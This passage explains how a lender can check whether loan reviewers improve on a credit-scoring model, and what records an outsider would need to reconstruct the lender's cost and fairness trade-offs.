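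A lender can check whether its reviewers spot something the model misses by tracking the loans they approve against the model's recommendation. Suppose they approve 20 applicants to whom the model gave a 25% chance of default, and only two default. Those loans earn 800, whereas 20 chosen at random from applicants with the same rating would lose an expected 1,000. The reviewers may have spotted something, but random choice would do at least this well about 9% of the time. If 20 out of 200 defaulted, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The lender can't test refusals this way, because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid.

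Reviewers may often agree with the model because both are right, or because the reviewers accept whatever it recommends. To find out which, the lender can ask them to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If they agree with the model 75% of the time on those applications and 95% of the time when the score is visible, the score is probably changing many of their decisions. The lender would still need repayment data to learn whether the score improves those decisions.

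### The record an outsider would need

To hold anyone responsible for the trade-off, an outsider has to be able to reconstruct it. They can infer the cutoff from a log of applications and decisions, but not the reasons for it. A cutoff of 14.3% means that the lender acts as if a default costs six times as much as a repaid loan earns. It may be that a repaid loan earns 100 and a default costs 600, that a default costs 500 and managers added 100 for fear of publicity, or that a default costs 500 and a repaid loan earns only 83. To make these cases distinguishable, the lender has to record its estimates separately from any margin it adds to them.

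The models that a lender rejected can be just as informative. In an earlier example, model X had an approval gap of 20 points and earned 6,800, while model Z had no gap and earned 6,600. Closing the gap would have cost 200, or 10 per point, so a lender that chose X over Z must have valued each point of reduction at less than 10. Anyone who sees both models' results can work out this upper limit, even if the lender never wrote down a penalty weight or thought about one.

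| What the lender records | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| Estimated profit and loss, with any added margin | Whether the cutoff reflects costs or caution |
| Profit and approval gap of each rejected model | The most the lender was willing to pay for a smaller gap |
| Model version, inputs, rules and cutoff for each decision | Whether the system did what managers approved |
| Each override, its reason and the outcome of the loan | Whether reviewers improve on the model |
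| Who approved the model, when, and on whose advice | Who answers for the choice |

The memos described in the interview study contain some of this, including the alternatives a lender found and why it rejected them. They would be more useful if lenders wrote them before choosing a model, because someone writing afterwards for an examiner has a strong incentive to make the decision look inevitable.

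Few outsiders get to read such a record. Supervision is confidential, which the researchers think encourages lenders to be candid with examiners but also keeps the public from learning what examiners accept. A refused applicant in the United States would usually have to sue and persuade a judge to order the lender to hand over the record, which the lender may no longer have by then.
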